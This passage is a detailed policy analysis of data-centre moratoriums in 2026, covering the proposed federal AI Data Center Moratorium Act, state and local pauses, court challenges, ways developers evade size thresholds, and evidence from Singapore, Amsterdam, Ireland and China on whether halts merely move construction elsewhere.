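Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature passed one in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a $550 million project in the town of Jay, on the site of a mill that had closed in 2023. The legislature failed to override the veto, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Mills broadly supported the bill's aim, so an exemption for the Jay project might have prevented the veto.

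By June 2, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to ban data-centre development, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Michigan's ban would have run until April 2027, Oklahoma's until 2029 and Vermont's through July 2030. Michigan's was unusual in covering the operation of data centres as well as their approval, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. Kansas legislators proposed a halt only in counties short of water.

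Few of these bills got far. A South Dakota senate committee tabled that state's bill in February, and Michigan's governor opposed any attempt to block data centres (KBIA, *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*, 2026). Pennsylvania's governor chose to set conditions rather than pause construction. Since August, developers there have needed local approval before they can get state permits, and they must pay for their own energy infrastructure.

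### The federal bill

Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in the Senate in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24 with nine cosponsors. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy, has also called for a national moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

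The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers a data centre in either of two cases:

- The site develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size. The bill doesn't define "at scale".
- The site can draw more than 20 MW and has equipment typical of AI work. This means either at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack or cooling systems that bring liquid to the hardware.

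The second test would cover many sites that don't run AI, because other demanding computing also needs dense racks or liquid cooling. The bill has no exemption for hospitals, universities or government laboratories.

The bill's central provision is that construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" extends the halt to sites already under construction, and "upgrading" extends it to data centres already running. The bill counts server racks as part of a data centre, so an owner who replaced old accelerators with new ones would arguably be breaking the law. On that reading, the bill would limit purchases of AI hardware as well as construction.

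The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine for a company that keeps building. A company that needed no further permits might therefore face few consequences from the department, although a court could still order it to stop.

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensure that:

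- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, including through policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centres don't raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies;
- affected communities can approve or reject a data centre;
- new data centres create union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

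The export restriction would start on the day the bill became law. It would ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The United States wouldn't have those laws itself yet, and probably no other country would have a full set either. The ban would therefore cover nearly every country at first and ease only as other countries passed such laws.

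### Could Congress meet the conditions?

TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026), from a technology talk show, called the conditions "functionally unachievable without global coordination". It also objected that the bill makes no provision for diplomacy, even though it quotes AI executives who would support a pause only if other countries joined.

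The second objection is partly right, because the bill's operative sections do not require the government to seek an agreement with anyone. The sponsors rely on the export ban instead. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presents it as the way to stop a "global race", since countries that want American hardware would have to adopt their own safeguards. The ban gives other governments an incentive to do so, but they could refuse and build with hardware they make or buy elsewhere.

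The first objection is weaker, because none of the conditions for restarting construction depends on another country. Congress could require product approval, ban subsidies or give communities a veto through ordinary legislation. Some other conditions would be very hard to meet literally. No policy can guarantee that AI will displace no workers, and it would be difficult to prove that a large new user of electricity had not raised anyone's bill.

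But Congress would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. They are mostly a political commitment, because one Congress can't bind the next, and a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

The harder problem is passing any AI law at all. Construction now continues when the House, the Senate and the president can't agree, but under the bill the same deadlock would keep it frozen. The sponsors have a reason to want this, because a freeze would give AI companies a strong motive to support federal legislation. Ocasio-Cortez blamed the harms of AI on "the absence of federal legislation" (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). But a freeze would also let anyone who wanted a permanent halt get one by blocking every proposal. A fixed end date, or a mandatory vote in Congress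 after a year or two, would reduce that risk.

### Counties and cities

Probably well over 200 local moratoriums have been adopted so far, though nobody appears to keep a complete count. Sanders's office put the number at more than 100 in March 2026. North Carolina alone had 57 municipal pauses by November, and Urbano recorded eight new moratoriums across the country in one week of September. If that pace continued through November, it would have added more than 80. Some moratoriums have since expired, and developers' lawsuits have led several places to rescind or replace theirs.

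A typical local halt lasts about a year. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a 12-month ban, one of the first by a city, in August 2025. Tulsa, New Orleans and Birmingham have since paused permits or construction, according to Reader Supported News' *A Look at the Growing Movement to Stop Data Centers*, and Seattle has paused new sites while it studies their effects. In September, Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a halt after a state senator threatened legal action.

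Many local moratoriums respond to a single project. More than 350 residents attended a town board meeting in New York to oppose the proposed 300 MW Ranalli Lysander Data Center, and the board unanimously approved a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. A town with no proposed site can also adopt one as a precaution, so the number of moratoriums is a poor guide to how much construction they prevent.

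On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), overstates the result. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts only five full bans, three of them in Ohio, and twelve partial ones.

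Many of the other measures set a size limit, typically 25 MW, which still rules out most large AI sites. The average planned data centre is 83 MW in Virginia and 409 MW in Texas, according to Cleanview's July figures. One Kansas measure instead places a ten-year ban on any data centre that needs more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. A measure that voters adopt can be harder to undo than one a council passes, so some of these limits may outlast the pauses that governors order.

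### How much planned capacity do they touch?

Thomas reports that nine states with 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 41% of the national total, now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. That puts the national total at about 387 GW, which the table uses to estimate the largest share of planned capacity each measure could affect. The percentages are approximate because the New York and Virginia figures date from July and the national total from November.

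| Measure | What it stops | What ends it | Planned capacity in the area | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Building and upgrading of AI data centres, including work in progress | A law that meets the conditions and ends the halt | Most of the 387 GW, plus most of the 58 GW under construction | Not passed |
| New York Act | New state permits, from 20 MW | One year | 9.8 GW (2.5%) | Awaiting governor's decision |
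| New York Executive Order 62 | Discretionary environmental permits, from 50 MW | Final impact statement and findings | Slightly less than the Act | In force |
| Texas connection pause | New large grid connections | Decision after the audit and the regulator's meeting | 88.4 GW (23%), less off-grid sites | In force |
| Texas permit pause | State environmental permits | Ended by the outgoing governor | 88.4 GW (23%) | Lifted November 17; new pause promised for January |
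| Oregon request | State environmental permits | Governor or regulator | Less than 18 GW (5%) | Governor has asked for the pause |
| Virginia proposal | New data centres statewide | Three years | 36.4 GW (9%) | Proposed |
| Local measures | Usually zoning or building approval | Often 6 to 12 months; some are permanent | No national figure | Probably over 200 adopted |

Oregon's figure is an upper bound because Texas, Ohio, Georgia and New York together account for about 140 GW of the nine-state total, which leaves about 18 GW for Oregon and the other four states combined.

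New York has attracted the most attention, but its pipeline is about a ninth the size of Texas's and just over a quarter of Virginia's. It also has little operating capacity. Cleanview counted nine large data centres there, totalling 205 MW, compared with 17,378 MW in Virginia. The state grid operator's queue shows a larger pipeline, though Reuters notes that it also includes other very large users of electricity. Executive Order 62 cites nearly 12 GW of requests as of May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), and developers filed more than 8 GW of that in 2025.

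A permit pause stops much less capacity than developers have planned, because they announce far more than they build. Of the 300 GW announced for 2027 to 2030, Rystad Energy expects 121 GW to be completed in that period. Of the capacity it expects to be completed, 16% still needs approval. It estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, or about 3% of what developers have planned in the state. Extending the pauses by another year would delay more than 10 GW.

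These forecasts come from one firm and depend on its guess about which announced projects are real. If more of the speculative projects are serious, a pause would delay more. But even if the forecast that a Texas pause would delay a few gigawatts is far too low, the true figure would still be well below the 88.4 GW the pause could cover. The federal bill is different because it would stop projects that already have funding, permits and equipment.

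### What changed after the November elections?

The elections produced more promises than new moratoriums. Most of the winning candidates for governor who support a pause don't take office until January. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states where the winning or leading candidate had called for a pause. Thomas counted nine, including only governors and governors-elect who had promised or imposed one. In Texas, the first effect of the vote was to end a pause on permits, which Abbott lifted after he lost.

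Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause "all new construction", and Democrats won a majority on the commission that sets the terms on which Georgia Power supplies data centres. In Ohio, Amy Acton supports a moratorium until data centres use union labour, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy. She hasn't said whether she would impose it by executive order, and Republicans still control both chambers of the legislature. Georgia has 20.2 GW of planned capacity and Ohio has 21.9 GW.

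In New Mexico, legislators are discussing a halt of perhaps 18 months, and a few Democrats want an outright ban. KRWG reported that Nathan Small, an early supporter of Project Jupiter, now backs a moratorium. Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed one in July, worries that people who helped bring the project to the state will weaken the rules that follow. Governor-elect Haaland's promised order covers new large projects, so it may not affect Project Jupiter, which did much to turn voters against data centres.

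The federal bill has better prospects in Congress than it had in March, because Democrats will control both chambers. But it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would need enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and a probable veto from President Trump, whose administration wants faster construction.

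## Can a moratorium survive lawsuits and workarounds?

Trial judges ruled both ways on data-centre moratoriums in 2026. A moratorium is most likely to survive a lawsuit when a body with clear zoning power adopts it through the ordinary process, for a year or less, and applies it only to new proposals. Developers can get around many moratoriums because most have a size threshold or cover only some kinds of permit.

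Few moratoriums have reached a judge. By August, Heatmap, a climate news outlet, had counted over 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres, according to Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. In November, Legal 500 still described "a paucity of case law".

### Who has the power to stop construction?

A local government has only the powers its state gives it. Legal 500 notes that New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota expressly authorise local moratoriums. In other states, a town may have to rely on its general power to protect health and safety, which some courts read more broadly than others.

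The question is hardest to answer in Texas, where cities can zone land but counties generally can't. Almost half of the data centres planned there would stand outside any city, compared with 12% of existing ones, according to Goldenstein (2026) in The Texas Tribune.

In February 2026, Hood County's commissioners considered a six-month pause under a section of Texas law that one commissioner said applied to no other county. Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?* recounts that shortly before the vote, they learned that two state legislators had asked the attorney general to investigate any county that tried this. They rejected the pause by 3 votes to 2. KERA News (2026) reported that the pause failed 3–2 again later that month, when the county chose to ask the attorney general whether it had the power to impose one. Two other state representatives thought it did, according to Texas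 Scorecard. Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reported in *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* that the county kept its ordinary review process, and that in July a judge dismissed a suit by developers who wanted automatic approval for two projects.

Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium in May. A developer, RCM Hill, sued on May 27 for $100 million, and eight days later the commissioners replaced the pause with a checklist for developers. RCM Hill then dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to Mondaq. The repeal is weak evidence that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects, though K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) treats it as apparent support for that view. A rural county facing a $100 million claim has good reason to give way even in a case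 it might win, and Robert Paterson, a land-use professor, had told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the county was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and a purpose. The county's top official, Shane Brassell, still called the moratorium a success because some of the less honest developers had left.

Limits on officials' authority also apply to the conditions they attach to permits. On November 12, a judge struck down a St. Louis board's requirement that a 120 MW data centre supply 2.4 MW of its own renewable power. He ruled that the board could administer policy but not make it, according to KBIA's *Judge throws out some renewable energy requirements for Midtown St. Louis* (2026).

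A governor's order raises a similar problem. New York law sets deadlines for the environmental department's permit decisions, and a developer could argue that Hochul can't suspend those deadlines without the legislature. If she signed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, that argument would be much weaker.

### Procedure and permanent bans

A public body with the power to impose a moratorium can still lose in court because of how it used that power. Legal 500 lists missing public notice, an inadequate quorum and breaches of open-meetings law as examples. Many courts also hold that a council can't suspend an ordinance by resolution, which is a less formal act. Judges usually defer to a council that makes a general rule, but they want evidence on the record when a board decides a single permit.

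Imperial County, California, lost in court for lack of evidence. Its supervisors had used an emergency procedure to freeze data centres until mid-2027, which state law allows only against a "current and immediate threat" to health, safety or welfare. In a tentative ruling in August, Judge Jeffrey Jones found that the county had identified only "concerns and the possibility of conflict with regulations still being studied", according to KPBS's *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium* (2026). Dodd (2026) reported in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* that by late September the court had struck down the freeze and the county was drafting another. The developer still couldn't build, because another judge had ordered a full environmental review of his project.

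In states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, permanent bans conflict with the rule against exclusionary zoning, which generally prevents municipalities from excluding a lawful land use. A pause avoids the rule only while it is really temporary. Courts tend to accept about 12 months, according to Legal 500, and a town that promised a study and never did it would have trouble defending an extension.

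### Projects already under way

A vested right lets an owner finish a project under the rules that applied when it obtained a permit or committed its money. States differ on when the right begins.

Eco TIP West had spent $11 million on a planned 750 MW data centre in Chatham County, North Carolina, before the county adopted its moratorium in February. The land was zoned for heavy industry, and the company said it had relied on a county permit confirming that the zoning allowed its project (North State Journal, 2026, *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium*). In September a state judge ruled for the company (Beck, 2026, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*).

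In Nashville, by contrast, the developer has so far lost. DC BLOX had spent about $23 million on land beside the city's zoo and applied for permits in May, two months before the city adopted stricter zoning and a temporary freeze. The zoning appeals board decided that the application gave the company no vested rights, according to NewsChannel 5's *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*. A federal judge separately dismissed all nine of the company's claims against the city, partly because the company hadn't made clear what property interest it had lost. It may refile three of them, according to NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center*. DC BLOX had spent twice as much as Eco TIP, so having a permit seems to have mattered more than the amount spent, although the two states' laws also differ.

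In Missouri, companies linked to the developer Trent Overhue asked two courts to suspend moratoriums while their lawsuits continued. They won against Benton County in October but lost against Springfield in November, when the judge found no proof of irreparable harm, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). Neither decision settles whether either moratorium is lawful.

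The threat of a lawsuit is often enough to defeat a moratorium. Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a six-month pause by 5 votes to 2 after its attorney cited the Chatham case and advised setting money aside for litigation. But the proposal covered only new projects, as its sponsor pointed out in WFAE's *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (2026), so the Chatham ruling was a weak reason to drop it.

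### Must the government pay for the delay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the property's use severely enough. The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided 6–3 in 2002. A regional agency had barred almost all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use was automatically a taking.

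The Court disagreed, reasoning that land keeps some value if its owner can expect to build later. Judges must instead apply the *Penn Central* (1978) test, weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. After *Tahoe-Sierra*, an owner can't defeat a temporary moratorium with that argument but can still win on the facts. The Court also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

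The decision doesn't protect a county against claims that it lacked power, skipped a procedure or overrode a vested right. It also doesn't stop states from compensating owners more generously. Arizona's Proposition 207 requires compensation when a new land-use law lowers property values, unless the law protects public health. A developer is using it to seek more than $54 million from Phoenix over zoning rules that don't ban data centres, according to KJZZ's *Court* (2026). The judge told the city to prove that its rules were necessary for public health and scheduled a hearing for November 17.

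Landowners may also have to wait before they can sue. One Michigan city has asked a federal judge to dismiss a challenge to its one-year moratorium, arguing that the pause isn't a final decision about anyone's land (Goldberg, 2026, *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature*).

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would be the most exposed to takings claims, because its open-ended halt would stop buildings on which companies have already spent billions of dollars. Its defenders could not rely much on *Tahoe-Sierra*. Courts might uphold the halt but still order the government to compensate the companies.

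### Interstate commerce and pre-emption

The Constitution's commerce clause restricts state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. A pause that treats local and outside developers alike is hard to challenge under this clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A state pause that exempted data centres serving only the state's own residents would be much more vulnerable. A federal pause wouldn't face this challenge, because the same clause gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

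Pre-emption means a higher level of government has already claimed authority over the subject. According to Legal 500, a developer in Eagan, Minnesota, argues that the city can't pause large electrical service because state law gives that job to the utility regulator. A town that limits buildings through zoning has a stronger legal position than one that limits electricity.

Two federal initiatives affect the states, but neither takes away their control of land use. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states over AI laws and called for legislation to override such laws. An order can't override a valid state law by itself, and the proposed legislation was to leave state rules on data-centre infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission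 to consider national rules for connecting users above 20 MW to interstate transmission lines. Such rules could weaken a state's pause on connections, but they wouldn't oblige a county to approve a building. They would also have little effect on the Texas pause because most of the Texas grid lies outside the commission's jurisdiction.

Congress could end most local pauses on data-centre construction with a law like the one it passed for telecoms in 1996. That law bars local rules that effectively prohibit telecommunications service, and in 2018 federal regulators relied on it to declare moratoriums on telecoms equipment unlawful.

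### Splitting a project below the threshold

Suppose a state halts permits for data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, and a developer wants to build 90 MW. The developer divides its land into five lots, puts each in the name of a separate company and files five applications for 18 MW each. Every application is below the threshold, so the developer can build all 90 MW. Under a 50 MW threshold, it would need only two applications for 45 MW each. Lowering the threshold makes splitting more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

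A company might split a 90 MW project into five 18 MW applications to stay under the moratorium's size limit. The remedy is an aggregation clause, which adds related projects together. The law might count all the capacity that one company and its affiliates propose within two miles of each other over five years. If officials took the applications in order, they could approve the first 18 MW, but the second would bring the total to 36 MW, which is over the limit, so the halt would stop the remaining 72 MW. If the law treated the five applications as one project from the start, the halt would stop all 90 MW.

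A test based on ownership alone is too easy to evade, because five unrelated investors could each own a building and lease it to the same cloud company. The clause should also count buildings together if they share a tenant, a private substation, a cooling plant or backup generators. A shared public substation is a poor test because it may also serve unrelated businesses.

The law must also say what counts toward the 20 MW threshold. If only computers count, a building whose computers draw 18 MW would be exempt, even if cooling and other equipment added 30% and brought the total to 23.4 MW. Counting the maximum power the whole site can draw, including any existing buildings, prevents this.

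Floor area is easier to check than power, but a limit based on it can miss very large power users. Durham County, North Carolina, exempts data centres under 100,000 square feet from its nine-month moratorium if they use closed-loop cooling and no diesel generators, according to WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026). The proposed Imperial County complex would draw 330 MW in nearly a million square feet. At that density, a 99,000-square-foot building, small enough for Durham's exemption, would draw about 33 MW.

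Environmental law already has a version of the aggregation rule. According to a Bot Mutiny blog post, *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026), the judge who ordered the full review held that officials had to consider the whole project before classifying its individual permits. A moratorium could use the same definition of a project, which courts know how to apply.

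The utility's files hold the best evidence that a developer has split a project. A developer who eventually wants 90 MW usually has to tell the utility, which must plan lines and substations for the full amount. An inspector can compare that request with the permit applications and check deeds, company records and site plans for common owners and shared equipment. But counties may not have access to the utility's figures. Larissa Williamson, a Durham commissioner, warned that her county had "no enforcement powers over the electrical usage" and might be unable to verify the load that an operator certified. If state law allows it, a county could require disclosure of the utility's records as a condition of the permit.

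### On-site power and refitted halls

If the threshold counts only electricity from the grid, the developer of a 90 MW site can install a 75 MW gas plant and report a demand of 15 MW. The law should therefore count power from every source. Nashville's new rules go further by limiting on-site generation and requiring data centres to report their power and water use, according to NewsChannel 5's *Data center rules, rejected MOU*. Inspectors can find a gas plant through its air permit, fuel contracts and pipeline connection, and thermal images can show whether it is running. Inspectors should also check the hour meters and fuel deliveries of backup generators, because an owner could run them every day.

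Refitting an existing hall is harder to stop, since the owner may not need planning approval. Nashville's freeze covers zoning, grading and building permits but not trade permits, which typically cover electrical and plumbing work. A hall with 1,000 server racks that use 10 kilowatts each draws 10 megawatts. Replacing 200 of them with 100-kilowatt AI racks would raise the total to 28 megawatts without new floor space, if the wiring and cooling could handle it. A moratorium can close this gap by covering any increase in a site's electrical or cooling capacity.

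The utility's meter would show the higher peak, and applications for transformers or liquid-cooling pipes would give earlier warning. But a meter can't show that an owner has replaced old accelerators with faster ones that use the same power. Residents might not mind that swap, because it adds no load to the grid. Anyone trying to slow AI would need equipment inventories, purchase records or inspections inside the building to detect the swap.

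### New labels and early applications

A developer can also describe the site as something the moratorium doesn't cover. Chatham County's moratorium treats cryptocurrency mining as a separate land use, so a county that paused only "AI data centres" might approve a mine whose owner later installed accelerators. Developers could make similar claims under New York's exemption for research and manufacturing. A company's name is weak evidence of what it will build. The data-centre developer in Imperial County, for example, is called Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing. It is safer to define a data centre by its power demand and equipment, and to require a new permit when the use changes. Inspectors would check the machines, because specialised bitcoin miners can't train AI models, and the leases that show who uses them. The definition still needs a minimum size, or it may cover the server rooms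 of ordinary offices and give a court reason to find it too broad.

Announcing a moratorium in advance encourages developers to apply before it starts. Filing early is worthwhile in North Carolina because a state statute, cited in the Eco TIP (2026) complaint, generally lets applicants choose the rules that applied when they filed. Filing dates will show a rush, and an inspector can identify placeholder applications by checking whether engineering drawings are missing or the developer has made no request to the utility. Officials can then reject incomplete applications, as long as the rules define a complete application.

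A county that imposes a moratorium without warning avoids a rush of permit applications, but it may need emergency powers, and then it has to prove an emergency, which Imperial County failed to do. Giving ordinary notice is slower but easier to defend in court. To limit the damage from early applications, the county can make new permits expire unless construction begins within a year, so that developers gain little by collecting permits for projects they aren't ready to build.

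## Does a local halt reduce construction or move it?

A developer who can't get around a moratorium can still build where it doesn't apply. Past halts suggest that much of the construction moves nearby if a neighbouring place has land, power and fast network connections, but it is harder to establish how much.

### How to measure leakage

The leakage rate is the capacity built elsewhere because of a halt, divided by the capacity the halt prevents locally. If a county's halt stops 100 MW and developers build 70 MW of that across the county line, leakage is 70% and total construction falls by only 30 MW.

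Both figures are estimates. Developers announce far more than they build, so nobody knows exactly what the county would have gained without the halt. The neighbour would have gained some data centres anyway. If it gains 120 MW but would have gained 50 MW without the halt, the leakage is 70 MW.

Some of the missing 30 MW may only be delayed. If developers build 20 MW of it in the county after the halt ends, the permanent loss is 10 MW.

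The length of a halt affects whether developers wait or leave. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites waits of five to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia. A developer well advanced in New York's queue could therefore lose more time by starting again in Virginia than by waiting out a one-year pause. A developer who hasn't chosen a site has much less reason to wait. Brent Gilfedder, a lawyer at King & Spalding, told Getlen that such developers would go to other states if they hoped to start construction within two or three years. He also expected some to stay and shrink their buildings to 30, 40 or 49 MW, which would reduce construction unless they built the rest elsewhere.

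Many local halts cover places where developers were unlikely to build anyway, so they displace nothing and have no meaningful leakage rate. The John Locke Foundation's energy analyst told Carolina Journal that where a site is viable, a moratorium may delay the project or push it to a neighbouring area.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore's pause began in 2019 without a law or an announcement. Developers found they could no longer get permits, and government agencies acknowledged the policy only in late 2020, according to BeBeez. Singapore had one of the region's largest clusters of data centres, with about 1,000 MW of computing capacity in 2021, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022).

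Construction continued for years after approvals stopped. JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* lists three data centres that opened in 2021, a Google site that opened in August 2022 and a Meta site due in 2023. Counting new openings in the first two years of the pause would therefore have made it look ineffective.

Singapore added roughly 150 MW of data-centre capacity a year between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. If it would otherwise have approved new capacity at that pace, a three-year pause in approvals would have prevented about 450 MW.

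Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, grew by more than that. DC Byte (2024) put its capacity at over 1,500 MW in February 2024, with most of it dating from the previous three years, which means growth of at least 750 MW. Dividing 750 by 450 gives a leakage rate of 167%, which is much too high to take at face value. DC Byte's total includes projects that were under construction, committed or at an early stage, and some of those may never open. Johor's lower costs and government incentives would also have attracted some developers without any pause in Singapore.

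But Johor's growth was so large that leakage could be high even if most of that growth had other causes. Leakage would reach 50% if developers had moved 225 MW from Singapore, or 30% of the 750 MW. This seems plausible, because industry accounts consistently describe Johor's boom as spillover from Singapore. Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore’s data centre investment prospects dim, says report* describes a "rapid migration" to Johor and to Batam, an Indonesian island not counted in the 750 MW.

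Johor kept growing after Singapore lifted the pause in 2022. It was Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-centre market in 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *Singapore spillover of data centres benefits Malaysia’s Johor* (2024). Johor may no longer have needed Singapore's restrictions to attract developers, or the restrictions may never have fully ended. Singapore now admits projects selectively, under efficiency and sustainability requirements (Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024)). In May 2024 it planned to add at least 300 MW in the near term, and perhaps another 200 MW for operators that use green energy, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*.

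BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) reports that Singapore provisionally awarded 200 MW of data-centre capacity in August 2026, well below what applicants had sought, and that the credit-rating agency Fitch expected much of the unmet demand to go to Johor. Singapore has in effect replaced its moratorium with a limit on each round of new capacity, and developers are still leaving.

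Singapore still got much of what it wanted, because it was mainly concerned about the electricity data centres used on its own territory. Construction moving to Johor would be a failure only if the goal were fewer data centres across the region.

### Amsterdam and the Dutch limits

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres in July 2019 because they were running short of land and grid capacity. They ended the halt about a year later, but allowed new data centres only in designated areas and limited the power they could draw.

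The Dutch government followed in February 2022 with a national freeze on data centres covering more than 10 hectares and drawing at least 70 MW. A site had to meet both tests, so a 100 MW data centre on eight hectares fell outside the freeze. The government later made the restriction permanent but exempted areas around Eemshaven, in the far north, and in Hollands Kroon, north of Amsterdam. Large American cloud companies already had sites in both places. The policy therefore steered very large projects towards existing clusters rather than banning them from the country.

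The best-known project to be dropped was Meta's planned campus at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, which the company abandoned in 2022 after opposition in the Dutch parliament. Meta has built a lot elsewhere since then, but it was expanding worldwide anyway, so no later project can be identified with confidence as a replacement for Zeewolde. The Dutch halts clearly changed where developers could build, but they can't be used to reliably estimate what share of the blocked construction moved elsewhere.

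### Dublin's grid limits

Ireland limited grid connections instead of buildings. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The regulator rejected a formal moratorium, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* calls the result a de facto moratorium. Developers had to generate power on site or build outside Greater Dublin, according to ITPro's *Data centers gobbled up 23% of Ireland’s electricity supply in 2025* (2026).

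Data centres' electricity use nearly doubled over the next four years. The table gives figures from Ireland's Central Statistics Office and growth rates calculated from them.

| Year | Data centres' electricity use (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of Irish metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
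| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Average demand from data centres rose from about 460 MW to 875 MW, which accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in Irish electricity use over the period.

The direction restricted new connection offers, but data centres that already had a connection could keep adding servers. A company might secure 100 MW, use 20 MW in its first year and take several more years to fill the building. The statistics office said both existing and newly connected sites contributed to the growth in 2022, according to Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022*.

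The limits may have had more effect later. Data centres added 1,261 GWh of demand in 2022 but only 690 GWh in 2025. If they had kept adding 1,261 GWh a year after 2022, they would have used about 1,390 GWh more in 2025 than they did, or an average of 160 MW. Some of that slowdown could have happened without the direction, and Irish statistics can't show how much of the missing demand went to other countries.

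In December 2025 the regulator replaced the 2021 direction with a new policy. Data centres can connect again if they also supply electricity to the wider market, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). Those seeking more than 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW) must meet several conditions, including providing generation on site or nearby that can run on demand, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of their annual use, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). A data centre drawing a constant 50 MW uses 438 GWh a year, so its owner would need about 350 GWh of new renewable power each year.

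Grid operators must also consider whether the local network is already strained. Data centres use roughly half of all metered electricity in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*. Under the new policy, a developer who would otherwise have left Ireland can stay if it pays for generation. This should push less construction abroad than a refusal would, but it will also prevent less construction.

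### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a useful test of a national halt because researchers can roughly track where miners operate. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to bitcoin's public ledger. The combined speed of these computers is the network's hashrate, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s).

Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling sharply before the June 2021 crackdown. The ban then removed a large part of the world's mining within weeks. The total hashrate fell to a low of 57 EH/s on June 27, had recovered to 194 EH/s, near its pre-ban level, by December 21, and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

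Between April and August 2021, the American share of the total rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, Rauchs reported. These increases exaggerate the migration, because when a country with nearly half the market drops out, every other country's share almost doubles even if no machines move. The absolute figures are better evidence. American mining grew from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Some of those machines were new, but many Chinese owners did move their equipment. In *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023), a sales manager at a large mining company in Kazakhstan said that calls exploded after China's announcement as owners looked for space.

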